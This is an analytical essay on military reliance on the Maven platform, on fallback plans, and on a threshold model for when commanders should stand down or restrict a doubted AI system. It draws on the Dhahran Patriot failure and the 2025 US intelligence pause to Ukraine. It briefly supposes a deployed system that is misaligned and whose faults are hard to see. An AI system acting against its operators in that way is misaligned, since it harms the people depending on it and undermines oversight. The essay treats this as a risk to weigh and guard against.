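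It is also unclear how fast the US could have struck without Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they are also counting targets, US forces could have struck nearly 500 a day in 2003 without Maven. The 38-day campaign averaged about 340 a day. Sustaining that pace without Maven would have been impossible by CSIS's baseline but possible, with many more staff, by the 2003 baseline. The two baselines may measure different work, since striking targets from a list prepared over months is easier than finding new ones during a battle.

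The 13,000 targets included 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, 1,500 in its air defenses and over 2,000 used for command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Planners could have listed the factories before the war, since factories don't move. Maven probably helped more with air defenses that a crew can move before a slow staff finishes its work.

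Classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Daily use of language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that such models read and write), roughly 45 times the earlier level. That averages 400,000 tokens for each of 50,000 users, more than a heavy user of a commercial chatbot consumes in a day, so automated processes probably accounted for much of it.

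The figures support the conclusion that staffs under pressure sent much more of their work through Maven, and that taking it away in those weeks would have disrupted them badly. This heavy use does not mean that software decided whom to attack. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a former senior defense official said people had wrongly concluded from Stanley's public demonstration that AI was running the war.

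### How the old ways of working disappeared

A command can easily switch off new software while the old system still runs beside it. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data, Stanley told the conference that Defense One covered. He did not name them or say whether any remain in storage. US European Command has built a Maven-based environment to replace its older shared picture of operations. In June 2026, an Army support group in Puerto Rico began moving to Maven from the Command Post Computing Environment, which displays friendly and enemy positions from servers the unit keeps. Maven needs only a user license, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). The change saves the unit from hauling equipment, but a unit that gives up its servers also loses a map it could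 run itself.

On July 7, 2026, the Marine Corps moved its situation reporting to ODIN, an application inside Maven that automatically gathers data on personnel, equipment and supplies. Units had previously written narrative reports, which each higher headquarters combined by hand. U.S. Marine Corps (2026) called the change "a definitive end to manual, document-centric reporting". Lieutenants who join after that date may never learn to write the older reports.

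Moving the data takes longer than installing the software. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, studied how AI could speed up ammunition resupply and air sortie planning. Individual units keep much of the necessary data in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets they designed themselves, and CSET calls access to it the main obstacle. It wants the Pentagon to make the data available to AI tools, which would let headquarters see shortages sooner. But a supply sergeant with a private spreadsheet can keep shells moving when the central platform fails, and units will have less reason to maintain such files once Maven holds the data.

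Staff also build their own tools on the platform. The Army teaches a 40-hour course in making applications with little or no programming. It is preparing a 10-day course in automating data flows and designing ontologies, which define how units, vehicles and places relate to one another in the software. In Puerto Rico, instructors gave an incoming unit copies of the dashboards used by the group it was about to replace, which put the unit months ahead of schedule. Copying a dashboard saves work, but it also adds to what engineers would have to rebuild on another platform. The Army is also adding Maven to the core course for mid-career officers at its staff college, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026).

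Published accounts disagree about who owns Maven. Terrill describes it as owned by the government. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that taxpayers paid for its development but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The second account fits the other evidence better. Stanley called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in his demonstration and told the conference he would rather pay for a license than own software. The military may still own much of the data, and the NGA has made its own recognition models. The Pentagon's ability to take any of this to another supplier would depend on its contracts. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the department was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including lessons about data-rights terms.

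Toh and Mullins argue that a military that rents its software has limited capacity to control it. Stanley likes the license because it lets the vendor improve the product without a new purchase each time, but it also means the Pentagon needs Palantir's cooperation for any deep repair. A misbehaving language model is easier to replace than the platform, and in 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Claude from Maven while keeping the rest of the system.

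A full replacement for Maven is years away, and the Pentagon may not want one. According to a GAO review reported by DefenseScoop, the Army is developing a separate command system and hopes to have it in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but has no detailed schedule for the units involved. DefenseScoop also reported that the Pentagon plans to combine Maven with other software in a single command suite. A former senior official warned that if Palantir's product became "the" command platform, it "would lock them in for a decade".

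### The case for one funded platform

Supporters of the March memo see Maven's permanence as a safety measure. Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. Before the memo, the NGA and the Pentagon's AI office shared responsibility for Maven. With one office in charge, it should be easier to tell who can order a fix or forbid a use.

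Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET and a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the services do not take on training and maintenance for a system until they see that it is a program of record. On this view, Maven had spread faster than its training and maintenance, and its new status would let them catch up. She also worried that the added structure could stifle the improvements that had made Maven popular.

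Supporters can also point to the faults of the older systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. A tired analyst who copies coordinates between screens can introduce an error that a shared map would avoid. Stanley called the old way "the most risky course of action".

The argument about accountability is persuasive, since somebody must have the authority to restrict a system before anyone can restrict it safely. The promise of testing is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had approved more AI suppliers without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. A shared map also does not correct old information. On the first day of the campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly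 because of outdated intelligence, according to Breaking Defense. When every headquarters works from the same record, an outdated entry reaches all of them, and there are fewer separate systems that might contradict it.

Feinberg's memo also shows how highly the Pentagon values continuity. In it, he told officials to change the transition schedule if any step would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter". Northern Command expected the program's move between offices to cause no disruption to its operations, and Transportation Command said it had no concerns about the move. Neither command told DefenseScoop how it would work if Maven stopped.

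### Working without it

The most detailed published fallback plan is the *PACE Communications Card* (2025) from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. PACE stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. For command between a division and its brigades, the primary path is a set of shared rooms on Maven and the Army's older command-post software. The alternate path sends short satellite bursts to a reduced version of the older software. The contingency path relies mostly on a military data link for aircraft and target tracks. In an emergency, the division uses long-range radio, couriers and paper orders. Staff check the primary path every 15 minutes and switch to the alternate after two missed checks.

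The card accompanies a short story about a war in the Baltic region and has no official force. In the story, told in Modern War Institute's *Prologue*, a division loses its shared picture of the battlefield, its commander pins up a paper map, and the troops hold on. But when a fire mission fails to pass between British and American systems, a Polish officer fires locally and the round lands among US cavalry. Because the events are fictional, they show how one careful writer imagines the fallback and are not evidence that a real division would manage it.

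The card's alternate path also relies on the Command Post Computing Environment, the software that the unit in Puerto Rico was replacing with Maven. If the Army removes that software everywhere, a division would have to drop straight to paths that carry much less information.

Nearly all the card's triggers concern lost connections, jamming or forged logins. The one closest to the problem of distrust applies when shells land in unexpected places or coordinates drift by more than 100 meters. The division commander or executive officer can then stop sharing fire missions with allies and return to voice and paper. A comparable rule might require a staff to stop using Maven's target recommendations after a certain number of bad ones. The card has no such rule, and none seems to be public for any command.

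The U.S. Marine Corps' order on reporting, *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), directs commanders to activate their Maven licenses and names no other way to file a situation report. Detailed instructions were to follow in a separate task order, which may include an alternative. Classified plans may fill other gaps.

Exercises provide some indirect evidence. In 2026, senior staffs from combatant commands practiced fighting in the Arctic with degraded radio communications, according to Breaking Defense's *First-of-its-kind electromagnetic spectrum exercise tests senior leaders in Arctic conditions* (2026). Crane's *Missouri Airmen Go Analog in Cyber Attack Simulation* describes how an operations group of the Missouri Air National Guard worked for four days without the internet, GPS, telephones or networked printers. Both exercises build useful habits, but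 neither account describes a headquarters that had been running a campaign on Maven and had to continue without it.

Commands have a reason to rehearse that even if they trust the software completely. Stanley told Congress that Iran attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, though he did not say that any of them served Maven. His office is installing more Maven-linked computers with forward units and plans portable data centers that can work without a connection. These would let commands keep using Maven if a cable were cut or a server bombed. They would not help a commander who no longer trusted what Maven displayed, because the portable machines would run the same software.

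## Why being under attack raises the doubt a state will tolerate

A commander who distrusts a system, and has never rehearsed working without it, still has to decide whether to run it. The decision depends on how likely the system is to be unsound and how much harm each possible mistake would do. An attack changes the amount of harm, so a commander can reasonably leave a system on during an attack even with doubts that would have justified switching it off in a quiet month.

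### The stand-down threshold

Let B be the daily net benefit of a sound system over the manual fallback, after subtracting the harm from its ordinary combat errors. Let D be the daily net loss, also compared with the fallback, if the system is unsound. Let p be the probability that it is unsound, either because it is misaligned or because it errs far more often than its operators believe. Running the system gains B with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so the expected gain over standing it down is

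(1 − p) × B − p × D

This is positive when p is below B/(B + D), the stand-down threshold. Doctors reason similarly about a treatment that helps the sick but harms the healthy. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives how probable a disease must be before treating it makes sense.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia sends 100 attack drones a night at a region. If the defense system is sound, it stops 85 of them. The fallback would stop 60, so the system prevents 25 more hits. Its ordinary errors do about as much harm as one hit, which leaves a net benefit, B, of 24 hits. If the system is unsound, it would do 200 hits' worth of harm beyond what the fallback would allow, so D is 200. The threshold is 24/224, or about 11%. A commander who sees a 5% chance that the system is unsound should therefore keep it on.

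Suppose only one drone comes each night, so B falls to 0.24. If D stays at 200, the threshold is about 0.12%, and a commander with the same one-in-twenty doubt should switch the system off. Under the larger attack, the commander can tolerate roughly ninety times as much doubt about the same software.

The 85 is realistic. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Ukraine downed about 82% of the 6,421 drones launched at it in November 2026. The fallback's 60 has no such support, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many drones Ukraine would stop without its software.

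The value of D assumes that an unsound system can do harm beyond missing drones. A system that stopped nothing would let through 60 more drones than the fallback, so a D of 200 includes another 140 hits' worth of other harm, such as shooting down the state's own fighters or an airliner. If an unsound system could only miss drones, D would be 60 on a night of 100 drones and 0.6 on a night of one, and the threshold would be 29% on both nights. A heavier attack raises the tolerable doubt only if part of the harm from an unsound system does not grow with the number of attackers.

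Friendly fire probably meets that condition, at least roughly, because the number of friendly aircraft in range depends little on how many drones Russia launches. But if a classifier failed mainly in mass attacks, a heavier attack could lower the threshold.

The quality of the fallback matters just as much.

| Situation | B | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drones a night, fallback stops 60 | 24 | 200 | 11% |
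| One drone a night, same D | 0.24 | 200 | 0.12% |
| Unsound system only misses drones, any number a night | 24 (for 100 drones) | 60 (for 100 drones) | 29% |
| 100 drones, fallback stops 80 | 4 | 220 | 2% |
| 100 drones, fallback stops 40 | 44 | 180 | 20% |

(D changes in the last two rows because it measures the loss compared with the fallback. The better the fallback, the more a state gives up by running an unsound system instead.)

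By the same arithmetic, the commander should restrict the system at a much lower level of doubt than would justify standing it down. Suppose manual identification would still let the battery stop 80 drones and would prevent the disasters that make up most of D. Full automation then adds only four hits' worth of benefit a night, and a doubt of 2% is enough to give it up. Between 2% and 11%, the commander should restrict the system, even though running it unrestricted would still be better than standing it down.

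### The firing threshold

Crews face a smaller version of the same choice every time an unidentified object appears on the screen. Let C_f be the harm from hitting a friend, C_m the harm from letting an attacker through, and h the probability that the target is hostile. The expected harm is (1 − h) × C_f from firing and h × C_m from holding fire, so the crew should fire when h exceeds C_f/(C_f + C_m).

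If letting a hostile target through is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire when the target is more likely hostile than not. If it is 49 times as bad, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 2% chance of being hostile. If it is only a quarter as bad, because other defenders will get another chance to stop the target, the crew should wait until it is 80% sure the target is hostile.

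Militaries have long followed this logic. *Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a report for the US Congress, compares two cases. An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, and one attacker that gets through can disable it. The US Navy's wartime rule was therefore to assume that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it showed that it was friendly or at least harmless. NATO planned to defend a wide area of Europe in layers, with fighters in front, then surface-to-air missiles, then more fighters in the rear. If one layer let an intruder past, the next could still catch it, so defenders treated an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they had evidence against it. Shooting down a friendly aircraft was equally bad in both cases, but letting an attacker past was worse for the carrier.

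Danger also affects judgment in ways that no rule prescribes. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that in US air-defense training, crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A crew with a Vulcan gun cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, which leaves no time for a second look. Gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also much more likely to call the next aircraft hostile. These exercise results suggest that human crews would make more mistakes in a heavy raid. A manual fallback relies on such crews, so comparing the software with calm people who have perfect eyesight will underrate it.

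The rule does not justify firing whenever there is doubt. The probability h depends on who is flying, and it can be tiny when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy ones, as they did around Patriot batteries in 2003. C_f also includes more than the loss of the aircraft and its crew. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that friendly fire damages morale and cohesion far more than equal losses from enemy fire, and that it can make the surviving troops too timid.

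Strict rules against friendly fire can also increase losses. *Avoiding Fratricide* includes a sketch in which total losses first fall as the rules get stricter, because fewer friends die, and then rise as more of the enemy get away. The sketch isn't based on data, and the one possible example it offers is disputed. Critics alleged that tight identification rules in 1991 let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet, while the Pentagon believed at the time that a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet. Still, the shape of the curve is hard to avoid. A rule against firing at anything would prevent all friendly fire from air defense, but nobody would want it during a raid because it would also stop air defense from firing at the attackers.

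### What a miss cost at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran Air Base did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

After the radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection. The computer then processed echoes only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer lost track of the Scud.

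The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and Patriot's 24-bit registers could hold only some of them. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. The resulting timing error is harmless after a minute, but it grows for as long as the clock runs.

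| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that this error alone should not have mattered. To follow a missile, the computer needs the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times carry the same error, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But when the Army adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted the time more accurately, and they missed some of the roughly half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error went into the prediction.

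On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli recordings in which the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, and because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach that limit after about 20 hours. GAO found that nobody in the office did this calculation because officials assumed that crews did not run their batteries for that long. Officials corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours when the Scud came. The corrected software arrived the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

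Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have fixed the fault without new software by resetting the clock to zero. Restarts every eight hours would have left the battery blind for at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the gate from drifting more than about 55 meters. With six batteries around Dhahran, commanders could perhaps have staggered the restarts so that neighboring batteries covered part of the gap.

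Dhahran supports only half of the argument for keeping a system running. It shows how much harm a miss can do and why a commander would dread any gap in the defense. But the battery had lost its ability to track Scuds roughly 80 hours before the attack because it had stayed on, so keeping it running no longer kept the defense working. Shutting it down permanently would not have helped either, since there was no manual way to stop a Scud.

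Twenty-eight deaths also overstate the average harm from the clock error, because a working battery might have missed as well. Estimates of the US success rate against Scuds fell from 40–50% to 5–10%, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). At the original rates, a correct clock would have saved 11 to 14 lives in expectation. At the lower rates it would have saved between one and three, which would still have amply justified a 90-second restart.

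In one documented case, fear of a gap in defense led US commanders to give up a way to check whether Patriot was sound. Portable recorders that could have captured its performance were available, but the commanders refused to use them because they thought the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use the recorders, and their data exposed the drift.

Pauker and Kassirer included testing in their analysis. Between the probability below which a doctor should do nothing and the one above which the doctor should treat at once, it is best to test first. Testing looks very attractive in the drone example. Suppose the attacks will last 30 nights, a fault would go unnoticed throughout, and a perfect test would take the system offline for one night. Testing results in a loss of 24 if the system is sound and a gain of 6,000 if it is not, so it is worthwhile at any doubt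 above 0.4%. Real tests are imperfect, and a quiet night offline may not expose a fault that appears only in mass attacks. But a state that could test and keeps the system running because p is below 11% has left testing out of the comparison.

### When the enemy learns of the gap

The model has so far used a fixed number of attackers, but an enemy who knows that a defense is down can attack harder. On June 5, 1967, Israeli aircraft struck Egypt's airfields at 8:45 a.m. Cairo time. Israel chose that hour because Egypt's dawn patrols had landed to refuel, the pilots were at breakfast, and many senior commanders were just getting to work. This gap in Egypt's defenses came from its daily routine and lasted perhaps an hour.

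Suppose Russia would double its attack to 200 drones if it knew that the system in the example was off. The fallback would still stop 60%, but 80 drones would get through instead of 40. Compared with shutting down, running a sound system would then leave the state 64 hits a night better off, and running an unsound one would leave it 160 worse off, so the threshold rises from 11% to 29%. An enemy that would exploit a shutdown therefore strengthens the case for keeping the system running. It also gives the state a reason to hide its doubts and to prefer a restriction the enemy cannot observe over an obvious shutdown.

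A recent case in Ukraine looks like exploitation, though the evidence is thin. On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection to Starlink, the American satellite network through which many of them receive commands, whenever they flew faster than a certain speed. Ukraine did not choose this loss of communications, but it opened the kind of gap that a stand-down would. Even after the connection improved that evening, drones could use it only up to about 161 km/h. That was too slow to intercept jet-powered drones, according to an official cited in AsiaOne's *Ukrainian drones are forced to slow down by sudden restrictions* (2026). An air-defense soldier in Kyiv told Lastovyria (2026), in *Trump's Starlink betrayal will cost lives*, that his equipment went dead as his vehicle accelerated and rebooting did not help.

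President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia tried to exploit the problem. More than 850 drones attacked in waves between the start of October 14 and 9 a.m. the next day, according to NV's *Russia hits Ukraine with over 850 Shahed drones during 'artificial' speed limit* (2026). Almost 360 of them flew at one region, Kirovohrad, in the largest attack on it since the invasion began.

But Zelensky also blamed the escalation on sanctions relief for Russia and on political pressure on Ukraine. Russia had already been bombing the power grid for several nights. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a speed limit that tightened to 60–80 km/h and then eased within days. The restriction came without warning, so Russian planners would have had only hours to react, and an attack of 850 drones usually takes longer to prepare. It seems more likely that Russia had a large raid ready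 and benefited from the timing, or at most enlarged the raid.

Ukraine's defenses still stopped 536 of the 580 drones that attacked overnight, or 92%, which is better than the November average. The comparison can't show that the gap was harmless, because the rate would be high anyway on a night with mostly propeller-driven drones. But it does suggest that the fallback, which included guns, missiles and aircraft that did not need the satellite link, was good enough to keep most drones out. As NATO's planners understood, a state with several independent layers of defense has less to fear from losing one.

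### Leaders who are losing

B and D measure what happens to the country, but a leader may count the losses differently. A leader who expects to lose office or go to prison after any defeat has little more to lose from a worse one. Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when such a leader takes a risk that is bad for the country because only an unlikely success would save the leader. If this leader ignored any harm from an unsound system beyond the equivalent of 50 hits, the threshold in the example would rise from 11% to 32%.

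A desperate government is more likely to keep a doubtful system on, but its desperation doesn't strengthen the case for doing so, because the country still bears the whole of D. This distinction matters to an officer or a parliament deciding whether to believe the government's explanation, though it matters little for predicting what a losing government will do.

Politics can also push leaders to switch a system off too early. The families of soldiers killed by friendly fire know whom to blame, but nobody can identify the people a switched-off system would have saved. Of 148 American combat deaths in the Gulf War, 35 came from American fire, and US aircraft also killed nine British soldiers, which caused a political row in Britain. If leaders in the drone example gave double weight to the friendly fire, which was equivalent to 140 hits, the threshold for switching off would fall to about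 7%.

Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the kind of war. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it sensible to compare deaths from friendly fire with enemy losses when a war's outcome is uncertain, and with one's own total losses in smaller wars, where the main question is how many lives will be lost in winning. The 35 Americans killed by friendly fire were equal to less than 1% of Iraqi deaths, if one accepts a figure of 20,000, but made up 24% of American deaths. A government fighting for survival can therefore accept a rate of friendly fire that would cause a scandal in a smaller war abroad.

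### The hope of stopping later

Commanders who keep running a doubtful system usually decide one night at a time rather than for the whole war, and this can be reasonable. Suppose again that the attacks last 30 nights, but that any fault becomes obvious on the first night and the commander then stands the system down. Continuing to run the system risks a single loss of 200 for the chance to gain 720 over the month, which raises the threshold to 78%.

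The threshold drops quickly if the fault is harder to see. With a 10% chance of noticing it on each bad night, the state would suffer between nine and ten bad nights on average, and the threshold would be about 27%. If the fault is never noticed, the threshold returns to 11%. The hope of stopping later therefore strengthens the case for running a system whose failures are frequent and visible, such as a camera that confuses trucks with sheds. It adds little to the case when the fault is like the one at Dhahran, which grew for four days until a Scud exposed it.

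Misalignment can belong to either group, but its worrying forms are hard to see, which also makes p itself hard to estimate.

Waiting also raises the level of doubt needed to justify stopping later, because crews who no longer practice the manual work get worse at it. If the fallback's success fell from 60 drones to 40, the threshold would rise from 11% to 20%. A doubt that justified stopping in March could then be too small to justify it in September, even though nobody had learned anything reassuring about the system. A commander who plans to stop later should at least keep the fallback crews in training so that stopping remains possible.

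### Losses that nobody can reverse

The most serious objection to this calculation is that it averages outcomes. Averaging works tolerably well for drones that hit warehouses, because a state that chooses correctly on most nights comes out ahead over a year. It does not work for a mistake that a state can make only once. For example, a system that assesses an adversary's intentions might wrongly report that a nuclear-armed enemy was about to launch, and its operators might act on the report. With D at 10,000, the threshold in the example is 0.24%, and with D at a million it is 0.0024%. If the possible loss has no upper limit, no doubt above zero is small enough to tolerate, and the argument for keeping the system running is reversed.

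A good argument for keeping a doubted system running is that standing it down can also do irreversible harm. Drones that get through kill people, and a country that loses its air defense may lose the war. Suppose defeat is the only outcome that matters. Let p be the probability that the system is unsound, a the added chance of defeat from standing down a sound system, and b the added chance of defeat from running an unsound one. Running the system is better when p is below a/(a + b). This threshold doesn't depend on how bad defeat would be, because that multiplies both sides of the comparison. If a is 2% and b is 10%, the threshold is about 17%.

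The claim that "we could lose everything" therefore does not settle the matter for either side, and both have to estimate a and b. Governments at war have an incentive to exaggerate a. Ukraine lost part of its satellite link in October without losing the war, and few single systems are likely to decide a country's survival in one night.

The reply also assumes that defeat and nuclear war are disasters of similar size. Nuclear war would be much larger, and a government that weighs only its own survival ignores the people in other countries who would die in it. The objection therefore still holds for any system that could plausibly cause a nuclear war.

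An air-defense battery with a faulty classifier can shoot down an airliner, as human crews have also done, but for most batteries the harm is limited by the range of the missiles and the number on the launchers. The battery's benefit is also immediate, so a state under attack may be justified in tolerating considerable doubt about it before standing it down. Commanders lose less in the first hour without software that advises them on whom to strike or what an enemy intends, and that software's worst mistake could be far larger. On this reasoning, being under attack gives a state less excuse for tolerating doubt about systems that help decide whether to widen the war.

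## What happened when an outside supplier cut off a belligerent

A state at war can rarely risk switching off a system just to learn how much it depends on it. Sudden cut-offs by outside suppliers are the closest thing to such a test. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. In February 2026 SpaceX began blocking Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without authorization, and in October Ukraine's own military terminals began to cut out.

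In each case the user lost data or connections but kept the AI itself. Ukraine still had Delta's map and the guidance software on its drones, but it had less information to put on the map and sometimes no link to a drone. Neither army had chosen to give up the service or stopped trusting it.

### A week without American intelligence

On February 28, 2025, Trump and Zelensky quarreled on camera at the White House. Early the next week, Trump froze arms deliveries to push Ukraine toward peace talks. On March 5, CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed on television that the US had also paused intelligence sharing and said both pauses would "go away" once Zelensky was clearly committed to peace, according to the Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*.

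Some of the intelligence had stopped earlier. A Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region said he last received an American coordinate for a long-range drone strike on March 3. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the whole pause from that day. Another officer said at least one launch group for HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had gone about a month without coordinates for targets more than 40 miles behind the front. The "week" was therefore closer to five weeks for some units, which makes a before-and-after comparison harder.

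The White House did not specify what it was withholding, so the details come mostly from officials and soldiers who spoke anonymously.

| Type of intelligence | What reportedly happened | What Ukraine still had |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates for HIMARS, including its longer-range ATACMS missiles | Stopped, for some units weeks earlier | Targets that its own drones could find |
| Data for long-range drone strikes | Stopped around March 3 | Older data and images from other suppliers |
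| Commercial satellite images bought by the US | The NGA suspended Ukraine's access | Images that Ukraine bought itself |
| Warning of aircraft, missiles and drones | Accounts conflict | Its own radars and other sensors |
| Information for protecting troops under attack | Continued | The same information |

The disagreement over warnings matters most for air defense. Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* relays a New York Times report that the pause affected information used to warn of missile and drone strikes. But US officials told CNN they were still sharing intelligence that helped Ukraine defend itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025* (Harward, Evans and colleagues, 2025) collected these accounts and concluded that the extent of the suspension was unclear.

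On the night of March 7, Russia launched 145 attack drones and decoys. Ukraine reported shooting down 79, and 54 disappeared, probably because of jamming. That left 12, so Ukraine's defenses against drones had not collapsed. Russia also fired two ballistic missiles, and Ukraine did not report shooting down either. Ukraine depends on American warning most for ballistic missiles, but two missiles are too few to show that the pause made a difference.

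Ukraine could still strike deep inside Russia. On the same night, its drones reached an oil refinery at Kirishi, over 800 km from the border. Ukrainian intelligence sources said the attack damaged at least one tank, while the regional governor blamed falling debris. A former US official had told reporters that Ukraine could continue long-range strikes without American help but would be "a little bit firing into the blind".

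Oleksii Teplukhin, the head of Griselda, explained in Kyiv Independent's *The Counteroffensive* (2025) that even against a fixed target such as a refinery, an attacker needs to know what has changed inside the site and exactly where the vital equipment is. In the first week of a cut-off, a planner may still have recent pictures from before it began.

Trump said on March 9 that he had "just about" restored intelligence sharing. It resumed on March 11 during talks in Saudi Arabia, after Ukraine accepted a 30-day ceasefire that depended on Russia's agreement. It is impossible to say how far the need for intelligence drove this political concession, because arms deliveries to Ukraine resumed at the same time.

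### The Russian advance in Kursk

Ukraine had held part of the Kursk region since August 2024. On March 8 and 9, 2025, Russian troops retook eight settlements there, compared with five in all of February, according to Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’ Blinded by Trump’s intelligence-sharing pause, Ukraine loses ground* (2025).

Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told Time that the pause had helped Russian forces advance. One officer said that Ukrainian troops could no longer use some of their best weapons. Ukrainian soldiers at the front told the New York Times that the loss was "especially problematic". A high-ranking US military official told the same newspaper that the pause had hurt Ukraine's ability to detect and attack Russian forces in Kursk. The US official's account is perhaps the most persuasive, because he was describing harm done by his own government's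 decision, while Ukrainian officials wanted the sharing restored and had reason to stress the damage.

HIMARS strikes had forced Russia to keep its supplies far from the front. The officer who described the missing coordinates expected a pause to speed up Russian assaults by letting those supplies move closer, which is plausible. Harward and colleagues saw no reports of HIMARS or ATACMS strikes supporting the Kursk operation on March 7 or 8. That fits the officer's reasoning, but two days without reports is weak evidence.

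But Russia had been trying to clear the region for seven months. It had retaken the western part the previous fall, then made little further progress. By early March, Russian shelling threatened the highway that supplied the Ukrainian troops, and Russian forces appeared to be destroying bridges to stop them from withdrawing. Russian sources claimed that their troops had exploited a failed Ukrainian rotation near Sudzha, the main town that Ukraine held. An army in that position could lose several villages quickly even with perfect satellite images. A sudden jump in captured settlements is common when a defense gives way after months of pressure, so the cause can't be inferred from the jump alone.

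The freeze on arms deliveries is a weaker explanation for such quick losses. Experts interviewed for AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* (2025) thought Ukraine could withstand it for at least a few months. A Ukrainian official expected artillery shells to last until May or June. Commanders may have started saving ammunition as soon as they heard about the freeze, but there is no report of this in these accounts.

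If lost intelligence was the main reason Russia gained ground quickly in Kursk, Russia should have done the same elsewhere on the front. Near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, a serviceman said satellite service "simply disappeared". Yet both armies had recently advanced around Pokrovsk, and Russian attacks toward Kharkiv gained nothing on March 8. The comparison is imperfect because the troops in Kursk had worse supply routes and, according to a Ukrainian government source, the pause affected operations inside Russia the most.

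The pause probably helped Russia finish an operation that was already succeeding. The evidence doesn't show whether Ukraine would otherwise have held on for another week or three months. Russia may also have attacked harder because it knew about the pause. Four days passed between the last coordinate in Kursk and the intensified attacks, which is enough time to bring forward an offensive but probably not to prepare one from scratch.

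### What Ukraine and Europe put in its place

Ukraine's first substitutes were its own drones and radio intercepts. The CIA had made the intercepts easier to get by helping to set up at least three secret bases that Ukrainians used to listen to Russian communications. Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said the loss of American images was not critical because European companies had satellites too, though he added that not all of them watched military movements.

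He seems to have been too relaxed, given how few satellites Ukraine had. According to Kyiv Independent, it had two of its own and one that Germany provided. The US had nearly 250 military satellites, while NATO countries had about 50 combined, a figure that must exclude the American ones. Maxar, the American company that supplied many of Ukraine's images, could photograph an important location every three to four hours. A Ukrainian soldier who worked in intelligence said such images showed Russian convoys moving early enough for troops to prepare. Without them, he said, the troops were "somewhat 'blind'". Still, nobody interviewed for the article considered the suspension an irreversible catastrophe.

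France said on March 6 that it would keep sharing intelligence. At the end of February, before the pause, Ukraine's military intelligence had signed an agreement with the French company Safran.AI for a sensor-fusion platform to analyze French satellite images. Better software can get more out of each image, but it can't find a convoy that no satellite photographed. Two Ukrainian officers told Time that European agencies would need time to help and were unlikely to replace the Americans soon. NATO allies could pass on some American intelligence, but they feared damaging relations with Washington.

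Calder Walton, who studies intelligence at Harvard, called a European replacement for US intelligence "possible, but doubtful" in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* (2025). He cited reports that the US supplies 75 to 80% of the intelligence produced by the Five Eyes, its alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He added that American missile systems need American data, and another country's data can't simply replace it. Ukraine would therefore have to replace some weapons as well as the intelligence they use.

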